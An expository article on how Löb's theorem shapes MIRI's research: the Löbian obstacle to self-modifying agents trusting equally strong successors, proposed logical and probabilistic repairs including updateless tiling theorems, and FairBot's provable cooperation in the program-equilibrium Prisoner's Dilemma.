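# Löb's theorem in MIRI's research: tiling agents, the Löbian obstacle and robust cooperation

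## Löb's theorem and why an agent cannot trust an equal successor

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what a system of mathematical axioms can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. In 2013 and 2014 a group of researchers applied it to computer programs that reason about other programs. Suppose an agent acts only on proof and can build a successor, or become one by rewriting its own code. Löb's theorem defeats the obvious argument that the agent can prove a successor which reasons exactly as it does will act well. The same researchers found that the theorem also makes it possible for two programs that read each other's source code to cooperate where cooperation seems to be against their self-interest.

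The work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to work on advanced AI. MIRI no longer puts research first. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it expected to give policy and communications higher priority, and its website now calls for a stop to AI development until someone has solved the problem of aligning smarter-than-human systems. The papers on successors and on cooperation both grew out of workshops that MIRI held in November 2012 and April 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, an October 2013 MIRI draft by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, is the paper on successors.

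### The theorem and its proof

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms together with rules for deriving sentences from them, precise enough that a computer can check whether a given text is a valid proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers. Its sentences are only about numbers, but we can code every proof as a number, so "there is a proof of φ in PA" becomes a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians write as □φ. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) distinguishes □φ from PA ⊢ φ. PA ⊢ φ is a statement made outside the system that a proof of φ exists, while □φ is a sentence of the system and can itself appear as a line in a PA proof.

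Anyone who relies on PA believes that whatever it proves is true. In the language of arithmetic, this belief becomes the soundness schema, which has an axiom □φ → φ for each sentence φ, where □φ means that PA proves φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ, in which case the implication adds nothing. The same holds for any stronger system of the usual kind.

The proof runs through a self-referential sentence. A construction due to Gödel gives, for any φ, a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to □S → φ. In English S is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The argument also needs three facts about the box. Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable. If PA proves both an implication and its first half, it proves the second half, and PA can verify this about itself. And PA proves □ψ → □□ψ for every ψ. Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ, and reason inside PA:

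1. Suppose S is provable, that is, □S.
2. S is equivalent to □S → φ, so that implication is provable too: □(□S → φ).
3. If S is provable, then it is provable that S is provable: □□S.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give a proof of φ: □φ.
5. By the assumption, □φ → φ. Hence φ.
6. Steps 1 to 5 have derived φ from □S, so PA proves □S → φ. But that is just S, so PA proves S.
7. Since PA proves S, it proves □S. With step 6, it proves φ.

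The proof uses the assumption only once, at step 5. The earlier steps hold for any φ, which is why such a harmless-looking premise has such damaging consequences.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". PA refutes 0 = 1, so inside PA the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Levine presents as a special case of Löb's.

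### A parent, a successor and two registers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model is deliberately simple. A parent, A1, has a goal G and a set of axioms T1. It takes an action only if it has a proof in T1 that the action achieves G or leaves things undisturbed. One possible action is to build a successor, A0, which follows the same rule with axioms T0. (The numbers count down from parent to child.) An agent that rewrites its own code also creates a successor, the program that runs afterwards.

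Suppose, for illustration, that the world contains two registers, and the task is to fill them with numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12. Success earns 20 points, leaving the registers untouched earns 0, and any other change earns −1000. A1 considers building A0 and leaving the job to it. It has A0's code in front of it, and would like to reason like this:

1. Either A0 leaves the registers alone, or it writes some pair of numbers x and y.
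2. If it writes x and y, then it has found a proof in T0 that x + y = 8 and xy = 12.
3. So x + y = 8 and xy = 12.
4. So building A0 either earns 20 or disturbs nothing, and A1 may go ahead.

The argument fails between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 has the form □φ, where □ now means provability in T0, and step 3 is φ itself. To get from step 2 to step 3 for any pair A0 may choose, A1 must be able to prove the soundness schema for T0. If T0 and T1 are the same consistent system, Löb's theorem implies that A1 cannot prove this schema.

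The numbers 3 and 5, for example, sum to 8 but multiply to 15. To rule out that A0 writes them, A1 has to prove that T0 contains no proof of 3 × 5 = 12. An inconsistent system proves everything, including 3 × 5 = 12, so A1 would have to prove that T0 is consistent. When T0 and T1 are the same system, that means proving its own consistency, which it can't do. A1 therefore cannot rule out the loss of 1000, and it does not build A0. A1 does not weigh odds, but an agent that did would build A0 as long as it put the chance of a wrong entry below about 2 percent.

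Nothing is wrong with A0, since anyone who trusts arithmetic can see that it will either write 2 and 6 or do nothing. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Fallenstein, a researcher who had attended two of the workshops, to explain the problem to outsiders, and her answer focused on this oddity. The designers trust the proofs of whatever system they gave the AI, because otherwise they would have given it a different one, and it seems reasonable that the AI should trust those proofs too.

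### Trust that runs out

A1 can build a successor if the successor's axioms are weaker than its own. Let T0 be PA, T1 be PA plus the soundness schema for PA, T2 be T1 plus the soundness schema for T1, and so on. An agent that uses T1 has the axiom that step 3 of the register argument requires, so it can build an agent that uses PA. Likewise, an agent that uses T2 can build one that uses T1. But no agent in the series can approve a successor that uses the same system, because each schema asserts the soundness of the system below, not of the larger system formed by adding the schema.

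An agent that starts with T100 can hand over to one that uses T99, which can hand over to one that uses T98, and so on. After a hundred generations, the agent in charge uses plain PA and has no schema left to draw on. Fallenstein speaks of an AI going through billions of rewrites, which on this plan would require billions of schemas from the start. Each successor's system also proves fewer theorems, so it may be unable to justify actions its parent could have taken, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

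The countdown still ends if the first agent starts from an infinite level. Let Tω be the union of all the systems T0, T1, T2 and so on, where ω is the first infinite ordinal (ordinals extend the counting numbers past the finite ones). Tω proves the soundness schema for every finite level but not for itself, so the first successor must use some finite level, perhaps the millionth, and the countdown proceeds from there as before. Starting from a larger ordinal only postpones this, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Some repairs stop the loss of strength, but they bring difficulties of their own.

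Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the obstacle to three demands on the agent, each of which looks reasonable alone. One is the Vingean principle, which says that a parent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. It is named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who held that nobody can foresee exactly what a smarter mind will do. A parent that ignored this principle could solve the register equations itself, find 2 and 6, and check that A0 will write those numbers, all without using the soundness schema. But the parent would then have done A0's work, and the method fails once the successor is better at mathematics than the parent.

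The tiling principle is that an agent's decision rule should approve successors of the same design, so that the pattern can repeat indefinitely, like tiles across a floor. This principle requires T0 to equal T1, and an agent that gives it up is left with the countdown. The naturalistic principle is that an agent should judge building a successor as it judges any other action, by its consequences in the world, without a separate rule for agents. A1 therefore has to show that A0 will have a proof, and then infer from this that the registers will be right.

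Without the naturalistic principle, the obstacle disappears, because one can add a clause to A1 that permits it to build any agent with the same axioms and the same rule. A commenter under *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a gentler introduction to the draft, proposed something close to this and noted the drawback that the agents could then never improve their fundamental logic. Another drawback is that the clause permits A0 because of its form, while A1 still has no proof that building it will turn out well. The clause would permit A0 even if loading its code into memory happened to overwrite the two registers. It also does not cover a machine that is nearly a copy, or one that would do the job better by other means.

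### Why this is not undecidability

The Löbian obstacle is not an instance of Rice's theorem, although people who know some computability theory tend to classify it as one. Rice's theorem, from 1953, is that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. Many particular programs can still be verified, and engineers routinely do this.

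A recent result about self-improvement does belong to the same family as Rice's theorem. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automated gate for proposed updates to an agent can always halt, accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. Given any gate that always halts, they construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. They also prove that even a gate that uses randomness cannot do the easier task of returning one improvement whenever the source of proposals contains one.

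This impossibility applies to a judge that must be right about every candidate, including candidates designed to defeat it. It disappears if the judge is allowed to reject good candidates, since a judge that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. The Löbian obstacle arises even when A1 has this freedom. A0 is not designed to defeat A1, its code is easy to read, and it follows the same rule as A1, yet A1 still cannot trust it.

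Moser and colleagues come closest to the obstacle when they discuss gates that require a proof for each update. Their main example is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It is a program that rewrites its own code once it has found a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. If the axioms are true, such a gate never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones. Their counting argument does not identify which ones. Löb's theorem points to one kind, successors whose good behaviour depends on the same sort of gate, at least when the parent cannot trace that behaviour action by action. A self-improving system can hardly do without such successors.

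### Does the obstacle matter for real AI?

Nobody at MIRI disputed the obvious objection that no real AI will work by proving that its actions are good. Yudkowsky announced the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where he described its content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He and Herreshoff chose a simple model because it exposes a difficulty clearly, and they did not predict that the difficulty would stop anyone from building AI.

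Yudkowsky defended the simple model by analogy with chess. He argued that anyone who cannot describe a perfect player with infinite computing power is confused about chess and has no hope of building a player with limited power, though that description is still a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. The analogy is good if the unlimited version of stable self-modification, like that of chess, is the real problem with a complication removed. Yudkowsky granted that he could not be certain of this. A commenter asked why the model built on proofs should turn out to be the relevant one, when a self-improving AI could equally be modelled as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that tunes its own evaluation weights. Yudkowsky answered that he would welcome a paper on the economy version too. He thought work on a question like this begins with a formal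 model that fails in a way one can state. That is a fair defence of the draft as a first step, though it leaves open whether the draft leads in a useful direction.

Fallenstein also gave Muehlhauser a positive argument for using proof. If an AI is to rewrite itself billions of times and keep its original goals, the risk at each rewrite must be tiny. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99 percent chance that the goals survive a billion rewrites. Testing samples cannot establish that level of confidence, especially about what a rewrite will lead to once the system is far more capable than its makers. Formal proof is the only known method that can. Muehlhauser raised a suggestion from Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, who would have first tried a martingale, a statistical process that can make failures at different steps coincide and so keep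 their total probability bounded over very long runs. Fallenstein replied that this allows somewhat more risk per rewrite, but that most rewrites would still need near certainty, which the martingale does not explain how to achieve.

Her other argument is stronger because it does not assume that future AI will use proofs. Löb's theorem is one of a family of results in which self-reference limits a system that is strong enough to describe itself. Others are Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth and Turing's theorem on the halting problem. Similar arguments show that simple ways of reasoning about oneself with probabilities fail. An AI that uses degrees of belief instead of proofs may therefore face a similar problem.

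Later in 2013, Steinhardt raised the matter again in the comments on Muehlhauser's post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. He wrote that people predict their own future behaviour well enough without Löb's theorem getting in the way, and that he had seen no argument that AI should be different. Researchers in program analysis prove facts about programs every day, even though the general problem is undecidable. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the draft at the November workshop, agreed that Muehlhauser was overselling some of MIRI's results but thought Steinhardt had missed the point. Humans may be able to reason that "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", but no known formal framework captures reasoning of that form. Christiano found this gap interesting whether or not it ever causes a disaster.

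Fallenstein objected to the comparison with program analysis, arguing that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. Steinhardt then proposed a program that can replace the function that chooses its actions, but only with one it can verify, for instance by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and checking the transitions between them. Because the program picks its own successor, it can pick one that is easy to check. Fallenstein replied that this works only if the parent can follow the successor's behaviour in detail. The first AI in a long series cannot do this for the millionth, whose design principles it does not understand. It has to argue that the millionth is safe because the one before it builds only safe successors, and so on back to the start, and that argument needs the soundness schema. She also observed that Steinhardt was using the forbidden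 step himself, since he thought the scheme was safe because the program accepts only changes with a proof of safety.

Steinhardt was not persuaded. He said that MIRI's argument was very abstract and that every concrete example he could think of from his own work on AI and verification was evidence against it. Fallenstein conceded that she could not give an example of a realistic self-rewriting AI that meets the obstacle, because she could not write down a realistic general AI of any kind. They did identify where they disagreed. Steinhardt accepted, with some hedging, her summary of his view, which was that the example of human reasoning makes it likely that some way of reasoning, closer to the human way than to formal logic, avoids Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for a system that modifies itself. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI research would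 find such a method without looking for it.

Steinhardt's side has held up better in practice so far. Moser and colleagues find that current systems that propose changes to themselves screen those changes with reward models, regression tests and automated reviewers, none of which requires a proof that the successor is safe. These checks also don't provide the guarantee Fallenstein wanted. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each new agent does better than the last on a timed test but worse on the same tasks without a time limit. With ten tasks, five accepted updates raise the timed score from 0 to 5 while the untimed score falls from 10 to 5.

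## How an agent could trust an equal successor, in logic and in probability

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set four tests for a repair of the Löbian obstacle. Every agent in a chain of successors, however long, must have axioms at least as strong as some base theory, such as PA. If an agent proves that, for every number n, it has a proof of φ(n), it should also believe that φ(n) holds for every n. It should trust its own code, so that once it has shown that it would find a proof of φ, it can act on φ without running the search. If it finds a copy of its own reasoner elsewhere in the world, it should trust the copy as much as itself. They offered two constructions and claimed only that these pass the first two tests.

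Löb's theorem also prevents an agent from trusting its own code. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may act once it has verified some sentence A. If it finds a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long, it can't act, because it lacks the soundness schema ("if A is provable, then A"). Building an assistant with the same axioms doesn't help. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine still has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the result.

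Weaver also showed that no consistent system of the usual kind passes the test on general statements, read literally. Let φ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in this system". The system can prove that every φ(n) is provable. If n encodes no such proof, a finite check confirms it, and if n does encode one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. A system that passed the test would conclude that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do. A repair can therefore pass at most a weakened version of the test.

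### A descent with no bottom

The countdown from T100 ends because the series is built upwards from PA and so has a lowest member. Herreshoff instead defined a series from the top down, numbered from parent to child. An agent that uses T0 builds one that uses T1, which builds one that uses T2, and so on without end. In the simplest version, each theory consists of PA plus the soundness schema for the next theory. Each theory is weaker than the one before, but none is weaker than PA.

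This version is inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "at least one theory in the series is consistent". Suppose C is true, and let Tk be a consistent member. Tk proves that the next theory is consistent, so it proves C. Since Tk also contains PA, PA and C are consistent together. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA plus C proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system does that. PA therefore refutes C, so it proves that every theory in the series is inconsistent. But each theory contains PA and also proves that the next one is consistent, so each theory contradicts itself.

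Herreshoff avoided this by attaching a condition. In his version, Tn trusts the next theory only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for nearly all of mathematics). Mathematicians believe that ZF is consistent, in which case the condition holds for every n, and an agent can confirm it for its own n with a finite check. Each agent can therefore trust its successor just as in the simple version. But the series is now consistent, provided that ZF is:

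1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent. Then some number m encodes a contradiction in it.
2. At m the condition fails, so Tm adds nothing to PA, and everything it proves is true.
3. The theory before Tm adds only the claim that Tm is sound, which is correct. So that theory is sound too, and so on back to T0.
4. ZF can carry out steps 1 to 3. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T0 is consistent".
5. Now suppose T0 is in fact inconsistent. ZF can verify the contradiction, and with step 4 it proves that ZF is consistent.
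6. By Gödel's theorem, ZF is then inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T0 is too.

The drawback is that the agent holds a false belief. If every theory in the series also assumed that ZF is consistent, all the conditions would hold and the argument against the simple version would apply again. Each Tn therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that uses T0 can check any number and find that it doesn't encode a contradiction. Yet it is certain that some later number does, and that the agent in charge at that point will have no grounds to trust a successor, so it plans for a line of descendants that ends. It would also accept, as provably safe, a bet that a computer search for a contradiction in ZF will one day succeed.

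### An unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein's construction, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use identical axioms. It adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and an axiom for each statement φ: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. An agent using the theory can therefore trust whatever the theory proves, but with κ lowered by one.

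We can show by induction that all the theory's theorems are true, whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true because their condition is false, so they add nothing to PA. Now suppose that every theorem is true when κ is k, and let κ be k + 1. The new axioms then mean that whenever the theory proves φ(κ), φ(k) is true, which is what we supposed. So all the axioms, and hence all the theorems, are true when κ is k + 1.

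An agent built on this theory takes an action only if it proves that the action is safe for κ steps. Suppose it considers building a successor with the same axioms and the same rule, which will act one step later. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor will act only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps, and by the new axiom the action is then safe for κ − 1 steps. The step the parent spends building the successor brings the total to κ. So if building the successor does no harm during that step, the parent may build it, and the successor can reason about its own successor in the same way.

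Setting κ to a definite number, such as a million, would bring back the countdown, because the parent's theory could justify trust only in a theory with 999,999 in place of κ. With κ left open, both agents prove things about the same symbol, and the lost unit corresponds to the step that has passed.

But the agent can never prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, its axioms would give it the full soundness schema for every statement that doesn't mention κ, and by Löb's theorem the theory would be inconsistent. So the agent bases every action on a guarantee of safety for κ steps, but it can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case the guarantee covers no steps at all. From outside, we can see that the theorems hold for every value of κ, so an action that is provably safe for κ steps is safe forever, but the agent cannot draw that conclusion. No observation is evidence about the value of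 κ either, so an agent with degrees of belief would have no basis for judging how likely κ is to exceed a thousand.

Weaver wrote that the two constructions are "clever but they have a nonstandard flavor", and thought this probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. He proposed changing it by adding to the language a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. In his system φ implies that φ is assertible, but no rule derives φ from "φ is assertible". He also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, because with it the system would prove that a contradiction is assertible. The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, without running into Löb's theorem.

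Weaver then relaxes the machine's rule so that a proof that A is assertible permits whatever a proof of A would permit. The assistant's report is now enough, and so is the short proof that a long one exists. The rule also covers general statements, because if every φ(n) is provable, the system derives that "φ(n) for all n" is assertible. The machine still can't prove that assertible statements are true, but Weaver shows from outside the system that if the underlying axioms are sound, it never proves a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible.

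Delegating action is harder, since the parent has to approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but never act. If it must act, he falls back on unspecified numbers of his own, κ1 for the first agent, κ2 for the second, and so on. Each number is 1 greater than the one after it and counts how many times "it is assertible that" precedes the goal in that agent's rule. All the agents share the same axioms, but these rules no longer respect the relaxation that made the assistant useful, and Weaver only sketches how to restore it. Neither he nor Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had a single design that passed all four tests.

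A few people have kept working on the logical version. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) builds two logics of knowledge and belief that block the proof of Löb's theorem by dropping the rule that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) starts with a program that accepts provably safe successors but cannot prove itself safe, then changes the setup slightly to restore the program's trust in itself.

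### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent that works with probabilities might escape it. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked how much such an agent can know about its own probabilities. They proposed a reflection principle, which says that if the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, then the agent is certain that it lies between a and b. They proved that a coherent assignment of probabilities can satisfy this principle for every φ.

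The principle leaves the agent slightly uncertain about its own probabilities, because an agent that knew them exactly could not consistently assign a probability to some self-referential sentences. One example is the sentence "the agent assigns this sentence a probability below 30 percent". If the agent's probability for it were below 30 percent, the agent would be certain of that and would have to assign the sentence 100 percent. If the probability were above 30 percent, the agent would be certain that the sentence is false and would have to assign it 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 30 percent. The agent knows that its probability lies between 29.999 and 30.001 percent, or within any narrower margin around 30, but it does not know whether the probability is slightly below 30.

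However, an agent that knows its own probabilities cannot necessarily rely on them when a successor acts, because the successor will have learned more by then. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrated the problem with a bet on a coin that pays 50 on heads and 10 on tails. By the parent's probabilities the bet is worth 25 (as it would be if heads had a chance of 3 in 8), and the rule is to accept anything worth more than 20. But suppose someone offers the bet only when they know that the coin has come up tails, so anyone who accepts it receives 10. The parent's value of 25 is fair for the bet in general, but too high for a successor that is actually offered it. A successor that has learned that the coin came up tails will use different probabilities from the parent's, and the reflection principle gives the parent no reason to trust those.

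Another difficulty is that no real agent could compute probabilities that satisfy the principle. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method improves these probabilities over time so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits by betting against them.

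Abram Demski, who has worked on tiling for years, lost interest in the Löbian approach and came to prefer probabilities to proofs. He wrote in *seeking collaborators*, a call for people to join him, that probabilistic results could be strong enough "with much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also set aside reflective oracles, an earlier MIRI tool that lets agents with probabilities reason about each other by giving them access to the output of any computation, including their own. A parent with such an oracle could foresee everything its successor will do, which makes trust easy but violates the Vingean principle. Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so.

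### Updateless agents

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove three tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This is a weaker requirement than the proof A1 needed in the register problem.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. When a UDT agent observes something, it keeps its original probabilities and uses them to choose the response it would have wanted to commit to in advance. This deals with the coin bet because parent and successor now use the same probabilities, and the value of "accept whenever someone offers the bet" already accounts for the fact that offers come only after tails.

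The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money, and under most decision theories you should refuse. Before the flip, though, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays. Unlike a UDT agent, an agent that would refuse has a reason to rewrite itself before the flip.

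Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. This can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, is told that this is its second turn, and chooses again. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red on the other turn, it will press red now. UDT 1.1 fixes this by choosing all its responses together, as one policy, so it presses green twice.

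For UDT 1.1, trust requires only the assumption that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. If a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, another policy has it pretend to solder and then behave just as the rewired robot would. The two policies look the same from outside, so they are worth the same, and the robot never strictly prefers the rewiring (Theorem 1). Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this result, because a single computation settles every response in advance and no part of the agent has to trust another. A powerful agent can't work that way, and the result doesn't help with the Vingean principle.

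UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, so the question of trust arises. Theorem 2 shows that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given fairness and an assumption about coordination. The coordination assumption is that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each single response in that policy to be at least as good as its own response. This assumption rules out traps like the red button. The proof relies almost entirely on it, and Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable".

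Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from assumptions about how the agent reasons. One of them limits self-modification, so that each such action fixes exactly one other response and can't trigger further modifications. Suppose that this morning the robot could rewire itself to turn left at noon. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then turning left at noon anyway. This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.
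2. That is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one for this morning and one for noon, where the morning action involves no rewiring.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best morning action followed by whatever noon action a search over pairs would select. The robot need not know which action that is. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The robot is certain that a search over noon actions alone would select the same one. This is the coordination assumption, in a milder form.
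5. The robot is certain that it will choose its noon action by just such a search, because it knows its own decision procedure. So the value in step 3 is simply its estimate for the best morning action without rewiring.

Rewiring is therefore no better than the best ordinary action. The robot relies on its later self because of how that self decides, without working out what it will do, which is much closer to the kind of trust that A1 lacked.

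Step 3 is the weak point. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and concede that it is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". In the registers example, two whole numbers can have sum 8 and product 12 but not sum 8 and product 13, and a parent that hasn't solved the equations may not know which kind of problem it faces. Yet in the solvable case, step 3 requires it to value the successor's unknown answer at least as highly as it would value 2 and 6. An agent can also satisfy this assumption by overestimating how good its own future choices will be.

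Another gap in the theorem is its severe limit on self-modification. Demski and colleagues expect some limit to remain even in more realistic results, since an agent that changes itself permanently never sees all the consequences. The proof also uses estimates about the agent's own estimates, which need something like the 2013 reflection principle.

Logical induction is the obvious computable substitute, but UDT fits it badly. A UDT agent acts on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's original beliefs are close to arbitrary because it has done little computation by then. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it computes later whenever that helps, and they give a variant of counterfactual mugging in which ordinary UDT does this with evidence. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice flips. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after those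 particular flips, UDT uses them to estimate the bias and pays only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, UDT ignores the ones it saw and pays. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on logical induction would produce the same behaviour for the results of computation and would lead to a tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

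According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Garrabrant later suggested that the theorems might improve if the agent's separate decision points could communicate, and Demski began working out a proof with Claude 4 as an assistant.

The other follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, by Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who signs with a first name only, addresses step 3 directly. It allows the agent's estimate in that step to fall short by some amount ε. The later steps pass this error on without enlarging it, so rewiring can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. If the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the results, the average error tends to zero.

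The new proof still limits each modification to a single response. It also requires either an assumption about how the agent's choices at different points depend on each other, or that the agent commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions again and again, in an ever smaller share of rounds. The agent doesn't have to try rewiring itself, because pretending to rewire and then acting accordingly is worth the same. But even if the average error is zero, the agent may still prefer to rewire itself in occasional rounds, and if the change is permanent, one such round could affect all later ones.

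## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will

Löb's theorem stops a parent from trusting a successor that reasons as it does, but it can also guarantee that two programs that have never interacted each find a proof that the other will cooperate. The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

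In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport suggested that two equally rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Each should therefore choose the action that is better if both choose it. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. The idea remains controversial, partly because "equally rational" is vague. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, made the idea precise by replacing the players with computer programs that can read each other's code.

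### Cooperation between copies

In Howard's version, each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and returns C or D. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) supplied the standard solution concept. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

If two submitted programs each run the other's code to see what it does, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever finishes. Howard's program, which later researchers call CliqueBot, only compares texts. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another, and so on. Howard therefore split the program in two. The first part contains instructions, and the second is the first part in quotation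 marks. The instructions check that the opponent's code consists of the quoted text followed by the same text in quotation marks.

Two CliqueBots get 3 points each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Howard also imagined a tournament where five copies of his program and five programs that always defect each play every other entrant once. With the payoffs above, each CliqueBot earns 17 points and each defector 9.

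Howard saw that this cooperation is brittle. Anyone who inserts a few extra spaces into the code, and adjusts the quoted part to match, creates a new clique that defects against the old one. Preston McAfee had found the same solution in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula, so the two would have defected against each other, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. A CliqueBot could carry a list of acceptable partners, but its programmer would have to anticipate every one of them.

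Program equilibrium also allows outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since two programs that ignore their input and defect give neither player a reason to switch. More generally, Tennenholtz proved that if the players can reach a pair of average payoffs by choosing their actions independently, perhaps at random, and each gets at least 1, then some program equilibrium produces those payoffs. In one such equilibrium, player 2 always cooperates and player 1 tosses a coin between C and D, which gives player 1 an average of 4 and player 2 an average of 1.5. Each program plays its part if the other's text is the agreed one, and defects otherwise.

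### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted a program that could determine for itself whom to cooperate with. They started with FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA, of any length, that its opponent cooperates with it.

FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided that everything PA proves about the programs is true. A FairBot that used PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" could be exploited by an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. The opponent defects, but this FairBot can prove from its false axiom that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0.

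It is less clear what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. The first cooperates only if it can prove that the second does, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first does, and so on. Mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. But Löb's theorem settles the matter. Take two FairBots with different source code, and let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". PA can then reason as follows:

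1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates: □A → B. In the same way, □B → A. Both facts follow from reading the code.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Since PA proves A and B, each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate. The argument in PA needs only the implication in step 4 and doesn't have to follow one program's search through the other's. In the register problem, the parent needed □φ → φ for sentences such as 3 × 5 = 12, which no proof can make true. Here φ concerns what the programs do when they find a proof, so their code guarantees the implication.

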